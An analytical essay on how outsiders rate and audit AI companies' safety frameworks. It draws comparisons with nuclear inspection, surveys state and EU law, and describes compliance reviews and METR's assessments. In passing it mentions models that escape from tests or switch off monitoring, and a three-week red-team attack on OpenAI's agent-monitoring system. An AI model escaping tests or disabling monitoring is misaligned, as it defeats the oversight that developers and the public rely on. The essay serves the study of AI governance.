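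The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) rates American nuclear plants by sending people inside to watch them work. Utilities founded it in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Membership is voluntary, but every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) explains that the utilities set up INPO on the premise that one accident could ruin them all.

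INPO describes the system in its part of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, a report by the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). About every two years, a team evaluates each plant against standards covering 15 areas and examines its safety culture. INPO has about 375 staff, some of them on loan from the industry for up to two years, and it expected utilities to lend about 650 more people for short assignments in 2025. Many of the inspectors therefore run similar plants and know the work they are judging. Between visits, INPO's monitors follow performance data from every plant, and each monitor covers about six.

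In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's Jeff Place explains that inspectors write up a large enough gap as an "area for improvement". INPO then checks that the plant has corrected it. If a utility does not respond, INPO's chief executive goes to the utility's chief executive and, if necessary, its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the utility's membership.

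INPO gives each plant a written report and an overall numerical score, which the public never sees. Members must keep the reports confidential, and INPO does not share the details of one plant's results with other utilities. The main exception is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's collective insurer, which receives copies and looks for problems that could affect whether it can insure a member. Camacho reports that insurers also use INPO's standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and how much to charge. A bad evaluation can therefore cost a utility money even though it stays confidential. Utilities also have a financial reason to run their plants well, since recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million.

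The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Camacho adds that the United States has had no nuclear accident since INPO's founding, and that researchers at MIT found in 1998 that its work had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns. The absence of accidents is weak evidence on its own, because serious accidents are rare and the plants also had a government regulator throughout.

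Inspection has its own problems. Devanney, a blogger and critic of INPO, writes that the big utilities control it, that it has become "paperwork obsessed", and that its dues are about as large as a plant's liability insurance premium. If that is right, inspection can also lead to the means–ends decoupling that Bromley and Powell describe. New companies are also harder to recruit. Only one of the nine developers in a federal programme for advanced reactors has joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, told Camacho that it was too early to commit fully.

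### Where the comparison with AI holds

AI safety ratings share the main weakness of ESG scores. Raters depend on what companies choose to disclose, but users may think the scores measure conduct. SaferAI narrowed its evidence partly to avoid rewarding companies for publishing more, but the ESG evidence suggests that a rater can do this and still learn little about conduct. Kim's researchers, for example, could measure how specific a report was without knowing whether the company had done what it described.

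With only nine AI developers to compare, one unusual company can decide the result, which could not happen in Raghunandan and Rajgopal's study of almost 12,000 yearly observations of funds. But a rater can read all nine frameworks closely, and a team of inspectors could visit every leading developer, as INPO visits every nuclear plant. Nobody could do that for the thousands of companies with ESG scores. The nearest equivalent to INPO's visits in AI would be outside compliance reviews.

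AI also has no agreed outcome measure. Chatterji and Toffel could test whether ratings worked because companies had to report their toxic releases in pounds, and Raghunandan and Rajgopal could use federal penalties. No comparable figure exists to show whether a low grade has made an AI company more careful, and the incidents and benchmarks that raters use mostly concern different dangers from those in safety frameworks. California's new law may eventually produce a record of violations, but it would show only which companies had broken their promises, not whether those promises were adequate.

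The harms that frameworks address are also rare and extreme. An ESG rater who misjudges a polluter can correct the score when next year's emissions figures arrive, but an AI rater might learn of a mistake only after a catastrophe. The nuclear industry faces such harms too, but it has decades of experience with reactors, and engineers can compare plants by their unplanned shutdowns and equipment failures. AI companies have begun to report possible warning signs, such as models that escape from tests or switch off monitoring. Nobody yet knows which of these events, if any, are as useful for judging the risk of a catastrophe as unplanned shutdowns are at nuclear plants.

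## What is the case for grading the text anyway?

Until somebody inspects AI companies as thoroughly as INPO inspects nuclear plants, outsiders can hold a company only to what it has written, which is a reason to want it written well. In Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), SaferAI's chief executive, Siméon Campos, recalls that companies at first "weren't even writing down their plans". Yoshua Bengio told TIME in a statement that the AI Safety Index helps hold companies to their commitments and can encourage competitors to behave more responsibly.

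### Making a breach provable

According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI committed in February 2025 to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain situations, but by August it said only "we may notify". An outsider could prove a breach of the February commitment by comparing the date xAI learned of such a situation with the date it called the police. The August wording leaves xAI free not to call, so even an auditor with every email in the company could not prove a breach.

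Precise wording doesn't provide the evidence needed to check whether a company kept its promise, though. Google DeepMind used to promise to update a model's safety case (the written argument that the model is safe enough) through red-teaming. In September 2025 it changed this to "may be updated if deemed necessary". An employee or an auditor could have caught the company neglecting the old promise, but the public would have struggled to, because the updating happens inside the company.

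The public can catch more when a company sets itself deadlines. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates and a log of every change. On 5 May 2026, ten days before one deadline, it postponed the first phase of an experimental security project to 30 September so that it could work on broader security improvements. In October it retired a goal on keeping its models aligned with their constitution, and conceded that it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended. Precise text like this makes it easy for anyone to see when work is late, but it is less useful for judging whether the work is good. Outsiders have to take Anthropic's word, for example, that its automated system for attacking its own safeguards matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons.

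### Showing that a commitment is possible

When one company promises something, its rivals find it harder to argue that no company could make that promise. Stelling and colleagues count this among the main benefits of comparing frameworks. Microsoft, for example, commits to retesting its models at least every six months, in case new tools or further training have made them more capable. Seven of the twelve companies barely mention the subject or leave it out. OpenAI's first framework included a dedicated workstream for finding new kinds of risk. No company scored above 10 percent in that area in SaferAI's study, so a rater who wants companies to do more can cite OpenAI's earlier policy.

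But a written promise is evidence only that a company was willing to make it. Anthropic's experience supports both sides. Its old policy led it to build what it calls ASL-3 protections, which include filters that block dangerous requests and tighter security against theft. Anthropic says the policy was a "forcing function" that got many departments to work together. This is probably the best example of a written commitment changing practice, although the account is Anthropic's own. But the old policy also called for security strong enough to stop government-backed thieves, and in February 2026 Anthropic decided it could not commit to this alone. By then, Williams and Freund report, many other companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

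### Scoring in the open

The twelve frameworks total little more than 100 pages, so a sceptic can read them all and check SaferAI's marks. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two more reviewed every score, but some errors remain. Stelling and colleagues report G42's governance score as 38 percent in their results and 42 percent in their discussion, and OpenAI's as 35 and 39 percent. These discrepancies are probably left over from an earlier draft and change nothing important, but a reader can find them and trace the right figures back to quoted passages. The Future of Life Institute made a similar error, listing OpenAI's overall grade as a C in its table and a C+ in its text. The published score of 2.28 points to a C, but outsiders can't recalculate that score because the individual reviewers' grades are confidential.

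Grading only frameworks also stops a company from gaining marks by publishing more papers than its rivals, but it leaves real safety work uncounted. Google DeepMind complained to TIME that the July 2025 ratings did not take all of its safety efforts into account. Campos agreed that Google does some good safety research but objected that it makes few solid commitments. A reader who wants to know which company is safer needs to know about both the research and the commitments. A grading method can be open and repeatable and still measure the wrong thing, as with ESG scores.

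### Catching a company that retreats

A rater who keeps old versions of a company's framework can show when the company has weakened its promises. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both scored lower in SaferAI's ratings in July 2025 than in October 2024. Anthropic fell to 35 percent, partly because it had changed its policy days before releasing its Claude 4 models, removing commitments to guard against insider threats by the time it released models that capable. "That's very bad process," Campos told TIME. Google DeepMind, which had scored twice as high as Meta in 2024, fell to 20 percent, while Meta rose from 14 to 22.

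These drops are weaker evidence than they look, because SaferAI changed its method between ratings. It made its criteria more detailed and stopped giving credit for research papers and system cards. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of research, so it could have lost marks without changing its framework. The evidence is stronger for Anthropic, because Campos could point to the commitment it had dropped.

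xAI made the biggest gain, from 0 to 18 percent. The only framework it had published by then was a draft, and in the same month it released Grok 4 without a model card. A score that can catch a company weakening its text can also credit one for little more than starting to write.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, was a much larger retreat. Anthropic removed language describing the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risk acceptable. The company's remaining unconditional promises are more modest, such as keeping at least its existing protections for models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It now recommends that the whole industry adopt stronger measures, such as security against state-backed thieves, and will adopt them itself if other companies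 do or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argues that if it stopped alone, less responsible companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund largely accept this, but think that by the same logic Anthropic is obliged to push harder for regulation.

They also point out that the old promise always had exceptions. The first version of the policy let Anthropic relax its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Many people still took the commitment to pause as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them. Stelling and colleagues quote the escape clause in their assessment of version 2.2. This is a good argument for grading the text strictly, because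 anyone who had read the clause closely would have known that the promise was weaker than many people thought.

Other companies have similar clauses. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* finds that six companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, consider how much risk their models add compared with competitors' models. In the summer of 2026, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that OpenAI had left room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, that Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments, and that Meta had also backslid. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board".

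### Why Anthropic still came first

Anthropic kept the highest grade for its framework, a B-. It may have stayed on top because its rivals had weakened their promises too, but that wouldn't explain the grade itself, since the institute asks reviewers to apply absolute standards instead of ranking companies against each other. Reviewers may also have thought the rest of the framework outweighed the lost commitment. They praised its definitions, thresholds, threat modelling and provision for outside reviews. Because the institute sets no weights within a domain, nobody can tell how much the lost commitment lowered Anthropic's grade.

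The index therefore exposed the retreat mainly through its comments. Axios opened its story on the index with the weakened commitments and gave the grades further down. Such bad publicity may well worry a company more than losing a third of a grade. But an executive who looked only at the grades would conclude that a company can drop its most expensive promise and stay in first place.

Low marks are a better answer to the charge that raters fall for good writing. SaferAI rated no company better than "weak" in July 2025, and the highest score in its later study was 34 percent. The institute's reviewers gave no framework more than a B-, and the institute complained of "weak teeth" in the frameworks. These graders are evidently hard to impress. But low marks show only that companies have not yet written what the graders want, not what would happen if a company tried. A company can also advertise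 first place whatever its score.

### What the law adds

A company risks more by making an empty promise when a government can fine it for breaking that promise. The main duties in California's SB 53 apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains that if such a company changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This requirement addresses one of SaferAI's complaints, that xAI and Google DeepMind had softened their wording without explaining why.

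The penalty section, reproduced by Counsel Stack (2026), covers a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Legislators had cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Several violations would cost more, and a public finding that a company had failed to follow its framework might hurt it more than the fine.

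SB 53 also forbids companies from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how they manage it, or whether they are following their frameworks. Companies have a defence if they made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

Critics think the law still relies too much on what companies write. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026) adds that companies have to describe what they do but not prove that it works. These are the same problems of adherence and adequacy, except that companies can now be fined for failures of adherence.

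New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework (quoted by Davis Polk), and to review it every year. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the original bill, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York differs from California mainly in giving its financial regulator broad power to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

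The European Union controls more of what a framework says. A company can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that it complies with the AI Act. It must then give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria, and carry out the measures the framework describes. Under the Act, the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A signatory is less able to protect itself with a vague framework, because officials can object to the text before anything goes wrong.

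Even without an AI law, the US Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company for statements that are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. It has long used this power against businesses that broke their own privacy policies. It could do the same to an AI company that claimed to run safety tests and did not, if it could show that the claim mattered to customers. This power also covers voluntary policies, so a company can't fully escape liability by keeping its boldest promises out of the framework it files for SB 53.

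### Specific for graders, vague for lawyers

A specific promise can improve a developer's safety rating but also increase its legal risk. If xAI replaced "may notify" with its earlier promise to notify the police "immediately", SaferAI would give it a better mark, but xAI would risk a fine each time it was slow. The law firm ZwillGen advises developers to comply rigorously with their frameworks because misleading statements may now bring civil liability. A cautious client could also respond by promising less.

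SB 53 limits how far a company can go in that direction, because it requires every framework to cover certain subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally. But a company only has to describe its approach to each, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the law a flexible framework that companies can fill in as they establish best practices. The law therefore does more to determine which subjects a company covers than how firmly it commits.

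The 2026 revisions fit that description. When Anthropic rewrote its voluntary policy, it removed radiological and nuclear risks and its references to cyber operations, but all of these appear in the separate framework it wrote for SB 53. Google DeepMind added coverage of internal use in April, which SB 53 also requires. Over the same period, all four companies that the institute criticised for retreating on pauses weakened their promise to pause, which was their most expensive one, or made it conditional.

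Anthropic now commits firmly to protections it already has in place and to publishing regular risk reports. Its roadmap sets out more ambitious plans, with dates and details, but it calls these "no hard commitments". It calls the Responsible Scaling Policy a "voluntary safety policy". When SaferAI had to choose between grading that policy and grading the compliance framework, it chose the policy because it was more comprehensive.

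There are innocent reasons for having two documents. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI wrote its Preparedness Framework for much larger disasters, so it wasn't meant to cover everything California asks about. Legal documents can also be specific. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework was specific enough about risk tiers for the Midas Project to accuse the company of a violation within months, though OpenAI's lawyers may well want less specific wording next time.

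Companies' most burdensome promises are becoming vaguer, but the law is probably not the main cause. Anthropic blames competition. xAI and Google DeepMind loosened their frameworks in August and September 2025, shortly before California's governor signed SB 53, although they may have expected the law. Ratings have done little to stop the trend, since both companies made their changes even though they lost marks for them. New York's regulator may have more success. It could use its rule-making power to require measurable thresholds, and companies could then no longer reduce their legal risk by leaving thresholds vague.

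## How could outsiders check whether a framework is followed?

A fine for breaking a safety framework deters a company only if somebody finds out about the breach. The most direct way to find out is to let an outsider inspect the company. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) call this a third-party compliance review in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. An independent organisation examines the company's records, interviews its staff, and assesses whether the company follows its framework.

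A compliance review checks whether a company follows its framework as written. If the company has promised to test its models every six months for knowledge of biological weapons, the reviewer checks that staff ran the tests on time and reported the results to the right people. An adequacy review, which needs different skills, would assess whether those tests could detect a dangerous model. An accountant can establish that a test took place without knowing any biology. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest that one of the Big Four accounting firms could lead a compliance review. These firms know compliance work and are used to handling confidential information, but they have little experience of advanced AI. A company could pair one of them with an evaluation organisation such as METR, which knows the models well but, as of 2025, had never carried out a compliance review.

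An outside review could also inform people within the company. Directors, senior managers and employees on other projects may not know whether engineers are following the policy, and staff sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have not reported to management. Competitors could use the results too, because several companies' frameworks let them consider how much risk their rivals are taking, which they now mostly have to guess.

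### What a reviewer would examine

Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence into four kinds. Structural information covers how a company intends to govern itself, and includes organisation charts, board minutes, signed statements from managers and interviews with executives. It is easy to collect and contains little sensitive information, but a reviewer can't tell from it whether engineers have stopped following the policy. Procedural information covers how the company puts the policy into effect. A reviewer can use written procedures, internal reports, approval emails and request tickets to trace what happened to a particular model.

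Reviewers gather operational information by interviewing ordinary staff, sitting in on meetings, reading message threads and following a task from start to finish, which can reveal habits that nobody has written down. Technical information comes from the models and the computers they run on, and includes test results, system logs, monitoring dashboards and the reviewer's own experiments. It gives the strongest evidence but would do the most damage if it leaked.

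With access like this, a reviewer could settle some disputes that outsiders have had to leave open. Dated training logs would show whether OpenAI halted work on Astra as promised, and dated test results would show whether Google tested the updated Deep Think before releasing it. But logs would not settle the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex, because OpenAI and the Midas Project disagree about what the framework requires, and someone has to decide that before anyone can check whether OpenAI complied.

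### Turning a promise into a checklist

The easiest approach is to grade each commitment as the company wrote it, on a scale such as compliant, partly compliant and noncompliant. Readers can easily match the results to the framework, but the reviewer has to interpret every vague phrase.

Alternatively, the company can translate its framework into controls, which are specific arrangements that a reviewer can test. The company starts with an objective, such as keeping a model's safety case accurate after release. Homewood and colleagues give a mock list of five controls for this objective, including two named people who monitor the safety case, a quarterly threat review and a meeting after each release. The reviewer tests a random selection of the controls and notes where practice differs from the list. Auditors in finance and technology commonly work this way.

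A company can also use a process maturity framework, which grades how well developed each process is, usually on five levels. Suppose a company has promised to forecast when its models will reach dangerous abilities. At the lowest level, it does little or no forecasting. At the third level, which is often the target, it makes forecasts consistently and managers use them in their decisions. Homewood and colleagues think such a framework is probably more than a compliance review needs, since the company must define several levels when only one counts as compliance.

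Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's policy gives staff an anonymous channel for reporting possible violations. To show how controls work, the table breaks that commitment into six illustrative controls, which are not Anthropic's own.

| Control | Evidence that would satisfy a reviewer |
|---|---|
| Every employee can use the channel | The reviewer opens it from an ordinary staff account and sends a test report |
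| The channel hides the sender's identity | System logs for the test report contain no name, account or device that points to the sender |
| Staff know about the channel | In private interviews, nearly all of a random sample of employees can explain how to use it |
| Someone looks into each report within 30 days | Dated case files show who investigated, what they concluded and why |
| Reports about the officer in charge go to someone else | A written rule names the other recipient, and a test report reaches that person |
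| Nobody suffers for reporting | Staff who reported under their own names confirm this in private, and their personnel records show no unexplained dismissals or demotions |

Staff might not trust a reporting channel even if it is anonymous and open to everyone. AIWI, a group concerned with whistleblowing at AI companies, recommends that companies also track how many reports they receive, how many are anonymous, how often reporters suffer retaliation and how satisfied they are with the process. A year without reports could mean that nobody broke the policy or that nobody dared to report a breach, and a reviewer would need the interviews to tell which. According to AIWI, Anthropic has informally shared some information about how its reporting system is used in a review with METR.

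Whoever writes the controls decides how hard they are to pass, and Homewood and colleagues expect the company, or a firm it hires, to write them. If Anthropic left retaliation off its list of controls, a reviewer could truthfully report full compliance even if the company punished people for speaking up. Readers therefore need to see the controls as well as the reviewer's result.

Writing down controls can be useful even before anyone reviews them. To do this for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI would have had to specify in advance what evidence of long-range autonomy triggers the extra safeguards. It might have chosen a convenient definition, but critics who saw it could have objected before the launch rather than after.

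### From a token review to a thorough one

Homewood and colleagues describe three versions of a compliance review, and companies can mix elements of them.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm with an AI evaluation organisation | Big Four firm with several kinds of specialist |
| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four kinds |
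| Method | Grade the framework as written | Short list of controls | Detailed list of controls |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company falls short | It delays nothing | It delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays certain actions until it complies in more key areas |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every year | Every year |

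They think leading companies could manage the minimalist or the more ambitious version as a first review. Outsiders would learn almost nothing from the minimalist one. An accounting firm would read the organisation chart and the board minutes and interpret an ambiguous framework, and the company would then announce that it had been reviewed. The company could also schedule the review for a time when it expected to do well. Such a review would be useful mainly as practice for a better one.

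The more ambitious version is a large improvement because the reviewer sees approval emails and talks to staff, and the company could face consequences, such as having to hold back a release until it fixes what the reviewer found. But the company still has a good deal of control, because it chooses the key areas in advance and, as Homewood and colleagues allow, might act only on findings it agrees with.

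Staff may also behave well for an annual review and relax afterwards. If the review came before each major release instead, staff would be most careful when it mattered most. Companies are likely to resist this, because the review could delay the release.

### How sure an auditor can be

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), a scale for how much confidence people should place in an audit. Auditors would verify a company's claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice, so an audit would cover both adherence and adequacy.

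| Level | What an auditor can conclude | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly how a particular system behaves, relying heavily on information from the company | Yes; it is the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | How well the company as a whole manages its risks, with more confidential access and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | The same with more confidence, because the auditor takes less for granted and examines more of the company | No |
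| AAL-4 | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | No |

For now, every clean audit rests partly on the assumption that the company did not try to deceive the auditor. That assumption is a serious weakness if a company is safety-washing on purpose, but less of one if most lapses come from haste, confusion or a shortage of staff, because a company that forgot to run a test is unlikely to have forged the results.

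An assurance level describes the audit, not the company, so auditors working at AAL-2 could conclude with fair confidence that a company is careless. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true. For instance, an audit of Anthropic's adherence in January 2026 would have been out of date by the end of February, when the company replaced its policy. Some of the paper's contributors work at organisations that might carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in the idea being adopted.

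### What outsiders have checked so far

METR has done the most outside checking, chiefly at Anthropic. In May 2026 it published a review of the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger of AI automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but found that the report's evidence did not establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of how its staff used its models, and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR accepted the conclusion only because of later evidence, including METR's own tests. Anthropic's argument also drew on confidential material, such as internal test suites and monitoring for signs of faster research, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

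For the next risk report, in August, METR read a private version as well as the public one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two versions differed. Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Its central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

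This finding bears more directly on adherence than METR's others, because a threshold has no effect until someone declares that a model has reached it. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). On 10 November, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The consequences are modest. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic committed in version 3.0 of the policy to pursue the relevant goals on its safety roadmap at this threshold.

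On the same day as the review, METR published a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team worked inside the company over eleven weeks, putting in roughly the hours of two and a half full-time employees. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

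Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgment of it. Bot Mutiny reports that, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. A company that can cancel part of an inspection midway still has a lot of control over what outsiders learn.

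Outsiders have tested safeguards at OpenAI as well. METR's *Updates* describes how a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this. METR has also piloted risk assessments with Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

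This work shows how dangerous some models are and how well some safeguards hold up, but it does not check each promise in a framework, as a compliance review would. Homewood and colleagues report that Anthropic and G42 have committed to commissioning such a review, but neither company appears to have published the results.

### What companies have promised

Anthropic's policy calls for an outside review of its main procedural commitments every year, according to Williams and Freund. Version 3.0 required outside review of a risk report only if the model was "highly capable", which Williams and Freund call a very high bar, and if Anthropic judged that it had significantly redacted the report. Anthropic says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review, and that the Trust must approve the choice of reviewers. Management therefore no longer has sole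 control over whether a review takes place.

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, with access similar to an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), these evaluators can, among other things, verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. If they do this thoroughly, it would be close to a continuous compliance review. Anthropic concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that nobody has settled how to fund them.

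METR's embedded team started in October. Its six members use Anthropic's equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) confirms that METR will publish its risk assessments, but Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

Other leading developers will soon have outside auditors too. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. That is a month before minimum standards for the companies' internal controls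 are due, on 31 January 2027. The pledge, as Anthropic describes it, could also be met by hiring an outside evaluator that tests a company's models without checking whether the company follows its framework.

### Objections to outside audits

An auditor who depends on a company for money may go easy on it. Homewood and colleagues accept that auditors want to keep large clients, and that a small firm may get much of its income from one such client. They recommend choosing a reviewer who sells the company no other services, and point out that auditors also have a reputation to protect. Brundage and colleagues propose stronger safeguards, under which auditors would disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs, and answer to a body that could withdraw their accreditation. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent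 on the companies they audit.

Outside assessors face problems besides funding. METR, for example, took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment and reports raising commitments of around $71 million in six months. Yet Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not independent, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. One member of the November team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

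METR (2026) wrote the first draft of a summary of tests on the model Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic could then review and edit the draft, and METR approved the final version.

Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, since it cannot compel Anthropic to hand over a document or act on a finding. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. But it has criticised them, and has published unwelcome conclusions about two of Anthropic's risk reports. Depending on Anthropic's goodwill has more obviously limited what METR can see and print than softened its judgments.

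Outsiders with deep access can also leak secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an Amazon Web Services insider noticed a flaw during a compliance review and later used it to access Capital One's banking data. METR had two incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models. In the second, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes they got no sensitive information but calls both incidents near-misses.

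Companies can reduce this danger by having reviewers read documents in a secure room, logging every file they open, and giving each person access only to what they need. Banks and cloud providers already let private auditors examine their security, and OpenAI has committed to outside audits of its security. A company that lets outsiders study its defences against theft would find it hard to argue that the minutes of a safety meeting are too sensitive to show them.

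Cost is a weaker objection, at least for the largest developers. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic amounted to a little over half a year's work for one person, plus the time of the staff who helped. A full compliance review would cover many more questions and cost more, but would still be cheap compared with training a leading model. Smaller developers have a stronger case, because some of the expense is the same whatever the size of the company. Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies save money by reviewing themselves first and fixing obvious problems before the outsiders arrive.

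Vague frameworks are harder to review. If a company's promises leave so much to its discretion that it cannot break them, a review could turn into what Homewood and colleagues call a box-ticking exercise. They propose that reviewers list every commitment that is too vague to check. The company could then rewrite those commitments, or at least define them in internal documents. Nothing would force it to, and a company that wanted an easy review would have a reason to keep them vague. Still, readers would learn more if reviewers reported that half of a framework was uncheckable than if they declared the company compliant.

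A narrow review can give false assurance. Anthropic's annual review covers its procedural commitments but not the strength of its safeguards, so the company could pass even if those safeguards were too weak. Employees may also withhold information because they fear retaliation, worry about confidentiality agreements or have a financial interest in the next launch. It helps to interview staff privately and for managers to tell them clearly what they may share with a reviewer. A published result should state which promises the reviewer checked, the period covered, the evidence used and what the company refused to provide. METR's table of the evidence it could not discuss is a good model.

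### Which results a rating could use

Raters can score only what somebody publishes. An announcement that a review took place would help them little more than a signature on a pledge. An overall result would help if the company also published the controls behind it. A summary report would be better, especially if the reviewer wrote it, because it could show which promises the company had kept. Even in the comprehensive review that Homewood and colleagues describe, only large customers, industry bodies and governments receive the detailed findings, under confidentiality agreements.

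For now, raters can use METR's published reviews, which show whether an outsider with confidential access accepted a company's account. Most of these reviews concern Anthropic, so raters can't use them to compare companies fairly. METR's embedded team should add to them. The annual review of Anthropic's procedural commitments would be more useful for judging adherence, but only if Anthropic publishes it. The White House's December deadline applies to hiring auditors and does not cover publishing their findings.

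## How much should adherence count in a rating?

Once auditors publish findings, raters will have to decide how many points a company should get for keeping its promises and how many, if any, for making them. People were arguing about this before auditors had published any findings. *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) announced a scorecard that gave companies some of their points for voluntary commitments. Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, replied that such commitments were "easily breakable", that nobody should trust them, and that the scorecard gave too many points for lip service.

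Hendrycks similarly complained that a company earned twice as many points for having someone research scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves) as for red-teaming. Outsiders can assess red-teaming, but a company could earn the research points without ever using scalable oversight on a model it released.

Others discussed safeguards that companies did not need yet because their models were not dangerous enough. Stein-Perlman suggested that a company could earn the points either by implementing such a safeguard or by showing that it could and had a good plan. Another commenter was uneasy about giving points for "just saying you'll do something", and ruled it out for the security of model weights, where a company should have to demonstrate that its defences work. But they could not think of a fully convincing demonstration. If a server withstood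 well-funded professional hackers, that would be good evidence for only part of a company's security.

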